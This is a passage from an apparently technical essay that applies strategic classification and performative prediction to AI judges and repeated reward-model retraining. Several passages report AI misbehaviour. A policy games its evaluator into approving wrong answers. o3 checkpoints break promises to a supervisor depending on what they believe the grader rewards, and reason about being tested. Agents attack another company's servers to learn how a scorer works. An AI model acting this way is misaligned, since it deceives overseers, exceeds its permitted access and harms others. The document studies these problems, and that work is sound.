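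The length of training therefore matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve reasoning problems, with an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions as the reward. Accuracy rose and then levelled off. When training continued far past that point, the model found ways to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept growing. The best-response assumption describes the end of such a run better than its beginning. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the fall in accuracy.

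### Why perfect rationality makes the theory brittle

People don't respond perfectly either. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that assuming they do leads to unreliable conclusions. Perfectly rational agents either move exactly to the threshold or stay where they are, which creates a pile of cases at the threshold and a gap just below it. American credit scores showed no such pile in 2003, although many lenders used a cutoff of 620. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show one while teachers could adjust their own students' marks, and it disappeared after reforms largely ended the practice. The teachers knew the cutoff and, unlike students, had complete control over the score.

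The assumption also affects retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with a single threshold, adding any share of agents who never respond can remove every stable point. In the earlier example, retraining raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and stopped there. If a tenth of the answers never change, the threshold again climbs in steps of 0.01, but at 0.59 the developer notices that the judge is rejecting good answers between 0.5 and 0.59. All the gamed answers have moved up to 0.59, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 would admit these good answers without admitting any more bad ones. The developer lowers it, bad answers gather at 0.5, and the threshold starts climbing again. Even if only 1% of answers never changed, retraining would not settle.

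Assuming that agents are perfectly rational also leads to strict rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare this assumption with a broad class of models in which agents never put in more effort than acceptance is worth and a lower threshold never hurts them. Under mild conditions, the most accurate threshold is at least as high for perfectly rational agents as for any others in the class. Good applicants therefore have to put in the most effort to get accepted when the threshold is set for perfectly rational agents.

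In their alternative, noisy response, each agent responds as well as possible to a version of the classifier whose parameters differ from the true ones by a random error with standard deviation σ. Some agents overshoot the threshold and others fall short, so the pile and the gap disappear. Noisy response also guarantees at least one locally stable classifier, meaning one that small adjustments would not improve, even when some agents never respond. Moving the classifier's parameters by a distance t changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most t/(2σ).

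Noise can reverse the advice that follows from the first view. In the threshold example, suppose each attempt to pass is aimed at a separate estimate of the threshold, with σ = 0.05. About half of those attempts then fall short. The 0.7 threshold, which was perfect without noise, misclassifies 12% of answers, mostly good ones that end up below it, while the 0.5 threshold misclassifies only 8%. More noise also lowered the best threshold in simulations by Jagadeesan and colleagues.

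This kind of noise is only a rough analogy for a trained policy's errors. Answers that fall just short of the threshold get low scores, so further training makes them rarer, but answers that overshoot aren't penalized. As training continues, more of the errors should therefore be overshoots. The KL penalty smooths the response in another way. If the judge only accepts or rejects, π* raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so answers don't pile up just above the threshold.

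### One learner or many applicants

Applicants act separately, while a single set of parameters produces all of a policy's answers. With a fixed judge, this makes little difference to the best response, because the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on the answers to others. One Contestant would do the same as a thousand selfish applicants. Sharing parameters does affect how training reaches that response, because a trick that raises the judge's score on one prompt can spread to others.

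If the developer refits the judge, the number of agents matters more, because together the agents determine the data it is refitted on. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares two ways people might anticipate the next model. In the first, everyone acts alone but tries to stay one step ahead of the others. A level-1 thinker responds to the current model. A level-2 thinker responds to the model the developer would fit if everyone else were at level 1, and so on.

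Zhu and colleagues prove that deeper thinking speeds up retraining but doesn't change the model it converges to. If everyone is at level 2 instead of level 1, the factor in the convergence theorem falls from ρ to ρ². With ρ = 0.5, the factor falls to 0.25, or to 0.375 if half the agents are at each level. At the stable model, retraining produces the same model again, so looking ahead gives nobody an advantage.

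In the second, people coordinate and choose their data for its effect on the next model. The population then leads the Stackelberg game, as the policy does in the third view. Suppose a learner predicts salaries from job titles and employees want high predictions. One employee who reports a false salary hardly affects the model, but if all of them report 10% more than they earn, every prediction rises by 10%.

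Zhu and colleagues prove that coordination brings no benefit if the population's utility is a fixed multiple of the learner's loss, which covers both complete conflict and complete agreement. In complete conflict, the population loses as much by steering the model as it gains, and in complete agreement, selfish choices are already best for the group. A judge and a policy are in neither position, since the developer fits the judge for accuracy and trains the policy for high scores. Steering could therefore help, as it did in the formality example, where a few terrible answers raised the average score of the rest.

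A policy could steer in this way more easily than a crowd, because it doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. But standard training is myopic, so it pushes the policy towards the level-1 response. The policy will steer only if training rewards steering or if it plans to steer. Humans also supply the labels, so the policy can't use the employees' method unless it can mislead the labelers.

### Selection by training and reasoning about the grader

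In strategic classification, Contestant reads the published rule and works out a response. Training can produce the same behaviour by making high-scoring answers more likely, even if the model has no representation of a judge. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes the computations inside a network and need not become the network's goal. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led it to recognize and collect trash.

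A model that reasons about its grader is closer to Contestant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. High scores alone don't show that a model is reward-seeking, because a model that simply does what its developers want may score just as well.

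To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs by training copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

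| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, as the strategic model assumes. The test covers only coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the documents influenced the models. But in a check where the answer was known, the method correctly identified whom three other models had learned to please.

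*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines what o3 wrote in its reasoning. During the same stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Its guesses about what would earn reward were sometimes wrong, so even a model that reasons about its grader may have the wrong idea of what the grader rewards. In one test, later training reduced reasoning about grading or oversight from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about these things or only stopped writing about them.

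Such reasoning can also motivate behaviour outside the task. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers during a test in July 2026, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Language models in the applicant's position

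In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) tested whether language models respond as strategic classification predicts. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, such as applying for a job or a loan. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised each person on how much effort to put into changing each feature, for instance by gaining education or opening credit lines. The researchers told the models the task but not the scoring rule. They then compared the models' advice with a best-response formula that used the rule and subtracted a cost equal to half the squared effort.

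The average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Setting | Best-response formula | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The models could sometimes beat the formula because these figures leave out the cost of effort, and the models sometimes recommended effort that cost more than it was worth. Xie and colleagues conclude that the formula is a reasonable stand-in for the models' advice at the population level. The loan results don't support this. The formula assigned most of the effort (0.861) to increasing the number of real estate loans and recommended a lower income, because the fitted rule happened to reward both. GPT-5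 assigned almost no effort to real estate loans and recommended a higher income, which was sensible but barely raised the score.

The advisers also spread effort more evenly and varied it from person to person, while the formula gave everyone the same plan. In hiring, the formula put 0.987 into computer skills and almost nothing into education. GPT-5 put 0.676 into computer skills and 0.383 into education.

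The experiment therefore shows how well general knowledge can replace knowledge of the rule. It is weaker evidence about training, where a policy receives a score for every sampled answer and can learn a rule's oddities without understanding them. For example, a policy trained on scores from the lender's rule would probably learn to recommend real estate loans.

### Which theorems survive

Some of these differences undermine a theorem, while others change only how fast or how far its result applies.

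| Difference from the standard agent | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|
| KL penalty and no original input | Breaks the first view's learning theorem |
| Noisy or incomplete response | Can change the best judge, but may make retraining more stable |
| Looking ahead individually | Changes only the speed of convergence |
| Steering the judge collectively | Changes the equilibrium |
| Acting on beliefs about the judge | Can make the distribution map incomplete |

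The learning theorem of Hardt and colleagues requires a separable cost of moving between inputs and a true label for each starting point. Training with a KL penalty provides neither, so the theorem doesn't apply, and changing its constants won't fix that. A developer can still choose the judge first and predict the response, but the prediction has to use π*, or a model of what training actually produces, instead of Contestant's best response.

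The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't depend on costs or motives, so a policy that falls short of the best response can still satisfy its conditions. Noise may help by lowering the sensitivity ε.

A model's beliefs about the judge are harder to accommodate. The theorem assumes that the judge's parameters φ alone determine the distribution of answers D(φ). But two developers with identical judges could get different answers if one model had read an accurate description of its judge and the other a false one. A developer could try to keep this information the same in every round, though a capable model might still work out from its training what the judge rewards.

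## Does repeated retraining of the judge settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. AI judges may well fail this condition. A small change in the judge can change the policy's answers a lot, which makes ε large, and a neural network's loss is rarely strongly convex, so there may be no valid γ.

### How the KL penalty affects sensitivity

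Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally likely under the reference model. The exact best response π* gives the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/λ)),

where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. If refitting the judge moves the gap from −0.1 to +0.1, the effect on the policy depends on λ:

| λ | Probability when the gap is −0.1 | Probability when the gap is +0.1 | Largest change in probability per unit of gap |
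|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 25 |

The sensitivity in the last column equals 1/(4λ), so it grows as λ shrinks. Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 in their experiments, where a gap of only 0.001 raises the favoured answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. With no penalty, π* switches completely as soon as the gap changes sign, so no finite ε bounds its sensitivity.

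This is essentially why Wolf and colleagues doubt that repeated RLHF meets the condition. But their argument is about the optimal policy, and training usually stops before reaching it. So the true sensitivity is probably lower than the formula gives, but they did not measure it.

A made-up example shows how λ can determine whether retraining converges. Suppose the judge has one parameter φ, a bonus for answers that open with a joke. Labellers like these jokes less as they become more common, and value one at 0.1 − 0.2p, where p is the share of answers that open with a joke. With squared-error loss, β equals γ and ρ is 0.05/λ.

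If λ is 1, ρ is 0.05. Starting from a bonus of 0.1, retraining gives −0.005, then 0.00025, and soon settles at zero. If λ is 0.01, ρ is 5. A bonus of 0.1 makes nearly every answer open with a joke, so labellers turn against jokes and the refitted bonus is −0.1. The jokes disappear, labellers miss them, and the bonus returns to 0.1. A bonus of zero is stable in both cases, but with the smaller λ, the bonus keeps alternating between 0.1 and −0.1.

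Raising λ would stop the cycle, but training could then improve the answers less.

### Judges that are neural networks

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume that the loss is strongly convex in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters. Squared error meets this condition even when the model is a neural network. They also measure a change in the model by how much its predictions change. This suits AI judges, since a policy in training responds to the judge's scores and not to its parameters.

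In exchange, they need a stricter form of sensitivity. The chi-squared divergence between the data distributions that two models bring about must be at most k² times the average squared difference between the models' predictions, for some constant k. This divergence is infinite if one model brings about cases that never occur under the other. The policy π* avoids that problem because it gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give.

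Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) refine the result in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. In their version, retraining converges if kM/γ is below 1, where M is the steepest slope of the loss as the prediction changes and γ now measures convexity in the prediction. They also show that, without further assumptions, retraining on the latest data can't converge faster than this theorem guarantees. Both versions require that blending two available models' predictions gives the predictions of another available model. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this requirement, and in that case Mofakhami and colleagues prove only that retraining gets close to a stable model.

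Neither paper considers AI judges, but we can apply the condition to π*. A small change in the scores moves π* by a chi-squared divergence of about 1/λ² times the variance of that change, so k is at least 1/λ. If scores and verdicts lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error, M/γ is 1, and the theorem requires λ to be above 1. The judge could then change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A wider range of scores would need a proportionally larger λ, which leaves the limit on the odds unchanged. So the theorem extends to neural networks but covers only training that changes the policy very little.

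### What failure looks like

Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with no stable model. In a version with a judge, φ is the judge's estimate of the share of answers with citations that are accurate. If φ is above 0.5, the policy adds invented citations to every answer, so the true share is 0. If φ is 0.5 or less, the policy cites only sources it has, so the true share is 1. The loss is the squared difference between φ and the true share.

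Retraining now produces the estimates 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each judge fits the previous policy's answers perfectly but has a loss of 1, the largest possible, on the next policy's answers. No estimate is stable, because the correct value is always on the other side of 0.5 from the estimate. The lowest performative risk is 0.25, at φ = 0.5.

The problem is the jump at 0.5, which makes ε infinite. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Actual graduation rates change abruptly at that threshold.

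Retraining can also fail to settle without a jump. If labellers always rate answers one point higher than the judge does, ρ is exactly 1 and the judge's estimate climbs from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the loss is linear in φ, and so convex but not strongly convex, the best refit always lies at one end of the permitted range, and retraining can flip between the two ends however small ε is.

A failed condition makes the outcomes in these examples possible but not certain. If human verdicts were fixed, and a judge could represent them exactly and had data on every kind of answer, a large ε would do no harm, because the policy's behaviour would not affect the judge. In the joke example the verdicts aren't fixed, because labellers' tastes depend on what the policy has been writing. In the citation example the judge can't represent the verdicts, because it can't distinguish real citations from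 invented ones.

### Finding a stable judge can be intractable

A stable judge exists even when ρ is above 1, provided that ε is finite, the parameters have a bounded range and the loss is strongly convex. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one, by retraining or any other method, is PPAD-hard in general once ρ is slightly above 1.

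PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical one is to find where a path ends in an enormous network of one-way paths, given the start of one of them. Following that path always works, but it may take exponentially many steps. Another problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows an efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

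The proof builds an arbitrary fixed-point problem into the way the data respond to the model. Let T be any continuous function that maps parameters to parameters, and suppose that deploying φ always produces the data point 0.99φ + 0.01T(φ). With squared-error loss, retraining moves the parameters to that point, so a model is stable exactly when T(φ) = φ. Finding such a point for an arbitrary T is PPAD-hard. Yet if T's output changes by at most five units per unit change in φ, ρ is at most 1.04.

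The problem becomes hard at some ρ above 1, and how far above depends on the tolerance δ, which is how far a model may be from exactly stable. By the measure Anagnostides and colleagues use, a tolerance of 0.001 makes the problem hard at a ρ of about 1.07. For ρ closer to 1, they give an efficient algorithm that works where plain retraining may not. They also prove a lower bound without relying on any unproven conjecture. If a method can learn only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining turns it into, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

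A developer could try to get below the threshold by penalizing large parameters in the judge, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. With a large enough penalty, for example, retraining would converge to a judge that gives every answer nearly the same score.

The hard cases are artificial, and there is no evidence that real judges resemble them. The complexity of finding a stable classifier in the game of Hardt and colleagues is still open, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect it may be easier. They prove hardness only for a variant in which Jury also influences what each change costs Contestant. That variant has some bearing on AI judges, because the developer sets the KL penalty.

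### Choosing a judge at random

A developer who can't find a single stable judge may still be able to find a stable mixture of judges. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo prove that many ordinary learning algorithms produce such a mixture for any distribution map.

The argument uses ordinary regret, which compares the learner's models with the best single model on the same data. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero for every sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing each model. Answers from a policy that has adapted to the judge form one such sequence.

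Suppose the developer runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds, producing judges φ₁ to φ_T, and then uses a mixture that picks one of them with equal probability. The mixture's expected loss is the average loss of the T judges, each on the answers it brought about. Because the algorithm has no regret, no fixed judge does much better on all those answers together, which is the definition of a stable mixture. The sampling errors from individual rounds average out to zero. The argument doesn't assume any limit on how strongly or abruptly the policy responds.

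In the citation example, suppose the developer refits the judge to the data from all rounds so far instead of the latest round alone. This is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. The estimates start at 1 and then go to 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, with the swings getting smaller. A mixture that chooses 0.5 half the time and 0.51 the other half is close to stable, because its loss is 0.255 and the best fixed estimate on the pooled answers has a loss of 0.25.

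The mixture's loss of 0.25 is far better than the loss of 1 from plain retraining, but a forecaster who always predicts 50% does just as well. The mixture is stable because its two judges make the true share unpredictable, and no fixed judge can do better on the resulting answers. So a stable mixture can be a poor judge. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can even have the highest possible performative risk.

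Choosing a judge at random is also different from averaging the judges' scores. In the example, half of the training runs use the estimate 0.5 and produce only accurate citations, while the other half use 0.51 and produce only invented ones. Training against a single judge with the average estimate, 0.505, would always produce invented citations, and that judge would not be stable. The developer must therefore draw one judge at random for each training run and keep it for the whole run. Drawing a new judge for each answer would have the same effect as averaging, because the policy would maximize its average score across the judges.

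The result requires a loss that is convex in the parameters. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example where every mixture of models has a loss at least 0.25 higher than some fixed model. Each model predicts a number φ between 0 and 1, the data point then equals φ, and the loss is lower the further the prediction is from the data. Every model therefore has the highest possible loss on its own data, and for any mixture, either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would do better.

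If the developer trains the judge as a full neural network, the loss isn't guaranteed to be convex either. But if the developer trains only the final layer, as Gauthier and colleagues did with their DeBERTa judge, the usual loss for preference comparisons is convex.

The number of rounds is a practical obstacle, because each round here means training a policy against a new judge. With gradient descent on a convex loss, the mixture's distance from stability after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If the steepest slope of the loss times the width of the parameter range is 1, guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.1 takes 225 rounds.

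A later algorithm by Farina and Perdomo needs only about d log(1/δ) deployments for d parameters and a tolerance of δ. Each deployment shows in which direction the loss falls, so the algorithm can discard a large part of the remaining range of parameters. When little of that range is left, it calculates how often to use each judge it has tried, with no further deployments. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when δ is below about 1/d. This greatly reduces the number of deployments for small models, but a judge with 1,000 trainable parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 would still need about 6,900 training runs, leaving aside constant factors. For a judge with billions of parameters, the gradient method's bound is more useful because it doesn't grow directly with d.

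If ρ is 1 or less, Farina and Perdomo show that the developer doesn't need to randomize. Averaging the parameters of the judges in the mixture their algorithm finds gives a single stable judge. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail.

The no-regret argument also applies when developers continue training the previous policy instead of restarting it, so that the policy's answers depend on every earlier judge. In that case, it guarantees that the average loss over the whole sequence of judges is nearly as low as the best fixed judge's loss on the same answers. It doesn't cover the different answers that the policy might have produced if it had been trained against a fixed judge throughout.

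### An experiment with four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining on language models. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The judges had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences and the gold reward. In each of the four rounds, they used new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

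Retraining the judge helped. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances under every method of combining the preference data. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold reward also narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in every version.

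The results depended heavily on how the developer combined the preference data. Training each judge on all comparisons so far worked best, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked slightly better than training on the latest comparisons alone, but not as well as using the full set. When the judges were small, averaging the scores or parameters of judges from different rounds worked no better than using the newest judge. With the larger judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the data.

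The policy's starting point mattered too. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training. Starting each round from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

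A better judge therefore isn't enough to repair a damaged policy. Retraining theory usually leaves out this problem because it assumes the data depend only on the current judge.

The flattening after three rounds is only weak evidence of convergence. Wolf and colleagues measured rewards and the gap between the judge and the gold model, but they didn't measure whether refitting still changed the judge. Four rounds are also few, since with ρ at 0.9 the judge could still be 66% as far from the stable point as when it started. And when the judge learns from all past comparisons, the newest round supplies half of the data in round two but only a quarter in round four, so later judges would change less even if the policy's answers were still shifting.

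Retraining did not visibly cycle, even though λ was so small that the formula for π* implies extreme sensitivity. One possible reason is that training stopped after a fixed number of steps, which probably left the policy short of π*. Another is that the gold model's verdict on an answer never depended on what else the policy wrote. Human labellers are less consistent, and their standards may shift as they see more of a policy's work.

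### Reusing old preference data

Theory gives some support for keeping old data. In the joke example with λ at 0.01, plain retraining alternates between bonuses of 0.1 and −0.1. If the developer pools the data, the opposite verdicts from the first two rounds cancel, the third judge's bonus is zero, and retraining settles there, even though ρ is 5. Pooling works so easily here because the example has only one parameter.

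Khorsandi and colleagues analyse retraining on weighted combinations of data from past rounds. Under assumptions close to those of Mofakhami and colleagues, giving equal weight to the last two rounds guarantees convergence up to a threshold of about 1.155 instead of 1. This is consistent with the hardness result for ρ just above 1, because the two results use different measures of sensitivity. The proof also works for more than two rounds, but the threshold it gives is highest for two. Reusing data changes how retraining approaches stable models, but not which models are stable.

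Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of past data can reduce the worst-case factor per round from ρ to below ρ/2. With ρ at 0.9, cutting the distance to 1% of its starting value would take about six rounds at best, instead of 44.

Longer windows did better in experiments than the proof suggests. The experiments simulated a lender whose applicants could revise some features after a likely rejection, and measured how much each new model's loss changed once applicants had responded to it. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds. Longer windows reduced it further, but using half of the past rounds was about as good as using all of them.

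Training the judge on all comparisons helped in the language-model experiment, as the theory recommends, but perhaps for a different reason. By the fourth round, a judge trained this way had seen four times as many comparisons as one trained only on the latest round. The constant-size sample, which mixes old and new data without increasing the total, was only slightly better than the latest data alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, and at most a small part from the steadying effect that the theory describes. Wolf and colleagues also credit the larger dataset.

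With pooling, the time needed to train each judge grows with the number of rounds. A judge too small to fit all the pooled data must also divide its capacity between the current policy's answers and older kinds of answers that the policy no longer gives.

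## Does the trained model game the judge or improve its answers?

A judge can stop changing while the policy's answers get better or worse. Most work on strategic classification doesn't separate these outcomes, because it assumes that people who change their features keep the same true label. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes this convention, under which every change counts as gaming. The first view's Jury follows it, since its payoff depends on judging the original input correctly.

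The convention fits the case of parents who buy books that nobody reads, but it fits training poorly, because developers train a policy to improve its answers. If a policy learns to check its arithmetic, its scores should rise. Under the convention, however, a judge that accepted the corrected answers would be making errors.

The first view's threshold example gives a very different result without this assumption. Answers of quality 0.5 or more are good, and Contestant can raise an answer by up to 0.2. If the increase is real, every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes no errors, but the share of good answers depends on which one the judge uses. With a threshold of 0.5, answers that start between 0.3 and 0.5 become good before the judge accepts them, so 70% of answers end up good. With a threshold of 0.7, only 50% do, because no bad answer can reach the threshold and so none of them improves.

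### Scoring rules that encourage improvement

A teacher who can't watch students study has to reward something visible, such as test scores, which students can also raise by cheating. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can still make studying the students' best choice.

In their model, a student divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, possibly with diminishing returns. The teacher sees the features but not the effort, and announces a rule that turns features into a grade. The rule must be monotone, so raising a feature never lowers the grade. The student then divides the effort in whatever way earns the highest grade.

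Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Cheating or copying raises a single score faster than studying does. But if both scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test carries between one third and two thirds of the weight.

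If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour instead, no weights will get the student to study. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying. That produces the same two scores and leaves 12 minutes to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to getting students to study. If some mix of other actions does as much for every feature as studying does, with less effort, no monotone rule can make students study. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features is enough, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights.

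By analogy with strategic classification, if a rubric adds up scores for several criteria, reweighting them won't help when a policy can meet all of them more easily by faking than by doing good work. The developer would have to add a criterion that faking doesn't meet, such as a check that the cited sources exist. The analogy is loose because a policy has no fixed budget of effort. What is easier for it depends on the reference model and on which behaviors happen to emerge in training.

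### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher already knows what each action does. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing incentives for improvement requires this kind of causal knowledge. They say a classifier encourages improvement if the average true label rises once people have responded to it, and gaming otherwise. This standard is lenient for training, because a policy past the peak of the overoptimization curve still counts as improved as long as its quality is higher than where it started.

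Their main example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions will produce better engineers only in the first.

The proof supposes that someone has a procedure for designing good incentives. Given data and the costs of changing each feature, it returns a classifier that encourages improvement, or reports that none exists. Anyone with this procedure could use it to discover causes:

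1. Take two directly linked variables, A and B, without knowing which causes the other. Treat B as the quality to improve.
2. Let people change A for free, and make every other change too expensive.
3. If A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. A classifier that accepts only people who make that change will encourage it, so the procedure returns a classifier.
4. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B. No classifier can encourage improvement, and the procedure reports failure.

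The result shows the direction of causation, and repeating the procedure for each link identifies the whole causal graph. Observational data generally can't determine this, no matter how much there is, so a procedure that always worked would need causal knowledge from another source. Step 3 assumes that some change to a cause improves its effect on average, which Miller and colleagues prove for a broad class of causal models. They add that the argument is not a hardness result, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

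An AI judge has the same problem with length, which can predict approval even if padding an answer doesn't improve it. A developer could test whether padding helps by lengthening some answers and asking people to compare them with the originals.

A judge can sometimes reward features that merely accompany quality and still encourage improvement. Miller and colleagues give an example where the classifier looks only at an effect of quality, yet people improve because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. Similarly, test scores don't cause understanding, but rewarding them can make studying worthwhile. However, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds that designing a classifier that encourages the right effort can be computationally difficult even when everyone knows the causal graph.

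### When every change is real

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that people who change their features really become what they appear to be. It shows that a classifier can then reach zero error from a finite sample, which is impossible in nearly all ordinary learning problems. In the threshold example, the developer only has to set the threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

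In an extreme case where everyone can turn into anything, the learner needs to find just one good example and accept nothing else, because everyone will then move to it. About 60 labelled examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, however complicated the true rule is. A judge that accepted only one good answer would be perfectly accurate, and the model trained with it would give that answer every time.

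Wrongly accepting a bad case is much more dangerous, because people may move to it. Attias and colleagues construct a problem in which people in the middle half of a range can't move, and all of them are good except those at one unknown point. Everyone else is bad and can move anywhere. The learner's data will almost certainly not include the bad point. A classifier that accepts much of the middle will often accept that point too, and in the worst case everyone outside the middle will move there. A classifier that accepts little of the middle rejects good people who can't move. The expected error is at least 25% no matter how much data the learner has, although the problem is easy when nobody moves.

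*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) shows that the best available classifier can have zero error when people do not change, while every available classifier errs at least half the time once people can improve.

These results favour cautious classifiers, which reject doubtful cases. In experiments by Attias and colleagues on three real data sets and one synthetic one, cautious models sometimes began with more errors, but their error fell quickly as people could improve more. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) gives the conditions under which a learner restricted to a given set of rules can succeed whatever changes people can make. The rules must meet the usual limit on complexity, and any data with at least one bad case must have a single most cautious rule that fits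 them, meaning that every other fitting rule also accepts everything this one accepts.

Sharma and Sun also allow for noisy labels. For example, a weak student may pass because the test happened to cover the only chapter they had read. With such labels, an accepted example is no longer a safe target. Human verdicts on answers are noisy too, so a judge that treated every approved answer as safe would run a similar risk.

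*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that changing a feature can raise someone's chance of a good outcome without guaranteeing it. If 70% of people with a certain score repay their loans, someone who raises their score to that level also has a 70% chance of repaying. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold then lies between the best threshold for people who don't respond and the best threshold for people who only game, and it can equal either.

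This model assumes that features still predict outcomes in the same way after people respond. That assumption fails when a policy pads its answers, because a padded answer doesn't become as good as other answers of the same length. For a judge, then, the case for caution is stronger than the case for expecting zero error. Caution also has a drawback, since the strictest of the error-free judges in the threshold example left the most bad answers unimproved.

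### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a judge overrates long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this may only redirect optimization towards the judge's other biases.

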